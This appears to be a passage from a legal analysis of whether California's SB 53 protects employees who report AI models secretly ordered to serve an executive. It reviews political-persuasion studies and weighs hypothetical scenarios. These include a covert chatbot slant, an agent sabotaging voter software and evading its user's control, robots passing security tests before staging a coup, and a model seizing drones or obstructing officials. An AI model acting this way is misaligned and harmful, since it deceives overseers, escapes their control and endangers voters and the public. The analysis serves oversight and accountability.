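| Order | More than $1 billion in property loss? | Single incident? | Danger to health or safety? | Reportable as a danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sabotage that includes hospitals or utilities | Possible, mainly if it destroys data or equipment | Yes, if one trigger can set it off | Yes | Probably |
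| Code sabotage of ordinary businesses | Possible, mainly if it destroys data or equipment | Yes, if one trigger can set it off | Usually not | Probably not |
| Theft | Yes, if the agent can reach enough money | Only for one huge transfer or a rapid series | Rarely | Probably not, but section 1102.5 protects a report of the crime |
| Commercial bias | Rarely, because lost sales and share values mostly don't count | Almost never | Rarely | Almost certainly not |

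## Election influence and seizure of power against the same threshold

Like commercial bias, the ordered political slant would have trouble meeting the damage threshold, because it also works through small effects on many separate people. It could still do serious harm. Experiments since late 2025 have shown that a short conversation with a chatbot can change people's political views, sometimes by more than campaign advertising does.

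### What the persuasion experiments found

Two large studies appeared in December 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, drew on 76,977 responses from adults in Britain. People rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes and rated it again. Compared with a control group, a model told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and a model told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most effective methods could move opinion by 26 points among people who initially disagreed, although about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate. Roughly two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

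The study in *Nature* tested support for candidates among more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, roughly one in 25 American participants and one in ten in the other two countries said they had changed how they intended to vote.

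Two papers from 2026 compare AI with human persuaders. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, a conversation with a chatbot raised support by about 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbot, since the video lasted a minute at most. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The AI models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

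However, when the researchers went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An executive who wanted to swing an election would therefore need the chatbot to reach people shortly before the vote, or repeatedly. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions under their own names. Conversations with AI raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were no better at getting signatures, and the increase in signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. So a slanted chatbot might help a candidate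 mainly by getting existing supporters to vote, which a study of opinions would not measure.

### A slant that nobody announces

In most of these experiments, the model argued openly for one side. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Under the political slant order, however, the chatbot presents its answers as neutral.

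The closest test of that is small and uses an old model, GPT-3.5. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested 299 Americans, who talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of the model without being told which. When dividing a pretend city budget, Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Participants who noticed the bias didn't seem to resist it any better.

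A model may persuade people without being instructed to. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions. The study compared the summaries with Wikipedia entries and had about 1,900 participants, according to Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe*.

Secrecy probably makes a slant more effective. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, then had ChatGPT argue with them about economics. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%. That gives an executive a good reason to hide the slant, but most of the effect remained even after an explicit warning.

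None of these experiments tracked how users of a popular chatbot with a hidden slant voted in an election. The participants were paid to discuss politics, while ordinary users may ask only one question, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. But a popular chatbot can reach far more people than any experiment. If a fifth of the voters in a state with 5 million voters asked the chatbot about the election, and 1% of those who asked changed sides, those 10,000 people would move the margin between the two candidates by 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close race but not most races.

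### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 model looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI said the behaviour emerged because the model could identify xAI as its developer.

Nobody has shown that Musk or anyone else at xAI ordered the behaviour, but the episode shows that an employee could prove little from a model's answers alone. A chief executive who had ordered such behaviour could give the same explanation xAI did, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was true. An employee would need the instruction itself, or training examples that reward deference to the executive.

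### Why a swung election is not a catastrophic risk

Even an employee who had the instruction and proof that it changed the election result would almost certainly not qualify for protection under the danger category. Persuading voters isn't on the list of conduct, and the effects come from many conversations over weeks or months rather than a single incident.

The harm is also the wrong kind, because what the losing candidate and the misled voters have lost is important but isn't property. A voter does have exclusive control over a vote, which is part of the Ninth Circuit's test for property, but the chatbot hasn't taken the vote away, since the voter still casts it.

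Two US Supreme Court decisions on federal fraud statutes offer an analogy. In *McNally v. United States* (1987), prosecutors had charged people who steered commissions on Kentucky's state insurance to a company that some of them controlled. The court held that the mail fraud statute protected money and property, not citizens' right to honest government. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), New Jersey officials had taken away traffic lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor who wouldn't endorse the governor. The court threw out the fraud convictions because the officials had not aimed to obtain money or property, although the scheme cost public money in wages.

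Neither case controls the meaning of "property" in SB 53, but both suggest that a court would hesitate to call honest elections property when the legislature didn't say so. *Kelly* is less useful for deciding whether side effects count, because SB 53's threshold doesn't depend on what the wrongdoer was trying to obtain. If a state had to hold the election again, an employee could argue that the cost was a loss of property. But that cost is very unlikely to reach a billion dollars, and a fall in share prices after a disputed result doesn't count.

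If the executive's candidate won and then started a war or closed hospitals, thousands could die. Even though the slant would have contributed, those deaths would result from the new government's decisions, not from an incident in which the model did something on the list. The definition also excludes lawful decisions by the federal government.

Political donations come slightly closer to the threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give to charity. If a chatbot lied to get money for a candidate, that could be theft by false pretense, but it would only qualify if the chatbot collected more than a billion dollars in what a court would call one incident.

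Section 1102.5 is more likely to protect the report. Federal law bars companies from contributing to candidates for federal office, so if the executive arranged the slant with a candidate's campaign, it might be an illegal contribution. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that could report it without showing any danger.

### Violence and election systems

A slant intended to cause violence could get much closer to the definition. For example, the chief executive might order that if the executive's candidate loses, the chatbot must tell the candidate's supporters that officials at a named counting centre are burning ballots, and urge them to attack the building that night. An attack by an armed crowd could easily kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident.

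The employee would still have to show that the model's conduct is on the list. The list doesn't include incitement, but it does include murder and assault, and in California a person who intentionally encourages a killing can be guilty of murder when someone else carries it out. A company would answer that the US Constitution protects much violent political talk, unless the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Constitution probably doesn't protect an instruction to urge an attack on a particular building on a particular night, but it probably does protect an instruction to make users angry about the election result, even if a riot might follow.

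So the slant adds nothing to the employee's case, which depends on the call for an attack, the target, the timing and the size of the likely audience. The case would be just as strong if the target were a football stadium. It is also uncertain how many people would obey a chatbot, because joining an armed attack is far harder and riskier than signing a petition.

An order to disable election systems has the opposite problem, because the conduct is on the list but the harm that counts toward the threshold may be small. Suppose a county uses a coding agent to maintain its voter registration software, and the executive has the agent trained to shut that software down on election day. If the agent acts alone, this is a cyberattack. The agent also evades the control of its user, the county. Voters wait for hours or go home, the county restores its records from a backup, and the loss of property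 might be a few million dollars. If the agent secretly changes the count and damages nothing else, the loss of property could be close to zero even though the harm to democracy is greater.

The employee could meet the threshold with evidence that the attack would spread beyond the election office. If the office shares a network with the county's ambulance dispatchers, shutting it down could kill people. Protection under SB 53 would then depend almost entirely on the evidence of code sabotage. Section 1102.5 protects the report in any case, because tampering with voting systems is a crime.

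### A coup with and without bloodshed

An order to help seize power can meet the definition more directly, because coups often involve weapons. Forethought describes several ways AI could help someone take over a country, and they give different results under SB 53.

In the most violent scenario, autonomous military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. If they fire on soldiers or a crowd without a human directing them, the killings would be murder if a human committed them, and the robots could cause 50 casualties within minutes. If the chief executive directs each attack, the unsupervised-crime clause probably doesn't apply. The evasion clause still applies, because the armed forces are the robots' user and have lost control of them.

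In another, AI systems hack into robots and autonomous weapons that the military already has. The plotters might win without firing a shot, but an employee could then count the weapons themselves as lost property. If the model seizes 1,000 drones worth $2 million each, the government has lost the use of $2 billion in property. The company would say that the government still owns the drones and may get them back. That argument is fair if the plot collapses the next morning but weak if the plotters keep the drones. Either way, the public is clearly in danger, because someone trying to overthrow the government would control a fleet of armed machines.

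A quieter coup might involve no weapons. A loyal model in government offices could delay orders, lose messages between officials and warn the executive of their plans. It would be evading its user's control, but possibly without killing anyone or damaging anything. The employee's best reply is that a coup meant to be bloodless can still turn deadly. A one in ten chance that rival units will fight and hundreds will die is surely a material risk. It doesn't matter that soldiers would do the killing, so long as the model's conduct materially contributes. This argument is good when the model handles communications between armed units, but much weaker when it drafts memos for a tax office.

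Forethought also describes a slower route, in which loyal AI systems help a government with surveillance, censorship and the targeting of political opponents until its leader can no longer be removed. Many people could suffer, but the harm would be spread over years and many separate acts. Forethought warns that atrocities could follow once a ruler no longer depends on human supporters. An employee would struggle to connect a future atrocity to a single incident involving the model the company is training now.

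| How the model helps | Conduct on the list? | Enough harm from a single incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Military robots attack people | Yes | Yes, if the attack could injure or kill more than 50 |
| The model takes over weapons without firing them | Yes | Arguably, from the value of the weapons or the risk of fighting |
| The model obstructs officials during a coup | Probably, because it evades their control | Only with a material risk of bloodshed |
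| The model supports surveillance and propaganda for years | Sometimes | Probably not |

These results depend on the employee also being able to show a specific danger, which is difficult if the order only tells the model to side with the executive someday.

### "Lawful activity of the federal government"

SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity shouldn't help the company if the chief executive is plotting alone. The army may be using the model lawfully, but the risk comes from a loyalty that the army doesn't know about.

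The exclusion is harder to apply when the order serves a federal official. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy AI-controlled robots during a crisis with a rival power, under pressure from a head of state who wants the robots to obey him. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first, so in some circumstances they will obey an illegal order.

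A company that built such robots for the US military could say that buying weapons and making them obey the commander-in-chief are both lawful. The employee could reply that the exclusion depends on where the risk comes from. If the danger is that a president will use the robots to stay in power illegally, it comes from unlawful activity, even if the purchase was lawful. The employee's reading seems better, because almost any misuse of government power begins with something lawful, such as a purchase or an appointment. But the company could fairly answer that nearly every weapon could be used to carry out an illegal order, and that the exclusion would mean little if that possibility were enough to defeat it.

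A hidden instruction would strengthen the employee's case. Suppose the president privately asks the company's chief executive for a model that obeys the president even when a court has forbidden the action, and the company conceals this from the military's testers. Or suppose the model must keep obeying that person after their term ends. A former president has no authority to command the armed forces, so this loyalty can't be explained as obedience to the office. Evidence that the model is loyal to a person, whatever office they hold, may be the most useful evidence an employee could find.

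An official's approval isn't enough for the exclusion to apply, because the activity must be lawful. The company might produce a legal opinion from a government lawyer, perhaps a classified one that the employee had never seen. But since the exclusion is part of the definition, the employee should need only reasonable cause to believe that the activity is unlawful. A court that followed the federal approach would consider what the employee knew or could readily have found out, which wouldn't include a classified opinion.

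The exclusion also covers only the federal government. It does not apply to an order to make a model loyal to a state governor or a foreign leader, even if that leader's activities are lawful.

A federal contract could also weaken the protection, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms. Such a contract is unlikely to require a hidden loyalty to a company's chief executive, but it might well forbid employees to tell state officials about a classified system. The employee could then report to a federal authority instead, which should work if the model is loyal to the chief executive. If it is loyal to the president, the employee may have to choose between a state Attorney General whom the contract forbids them to tell and a federal official who answers to the president.
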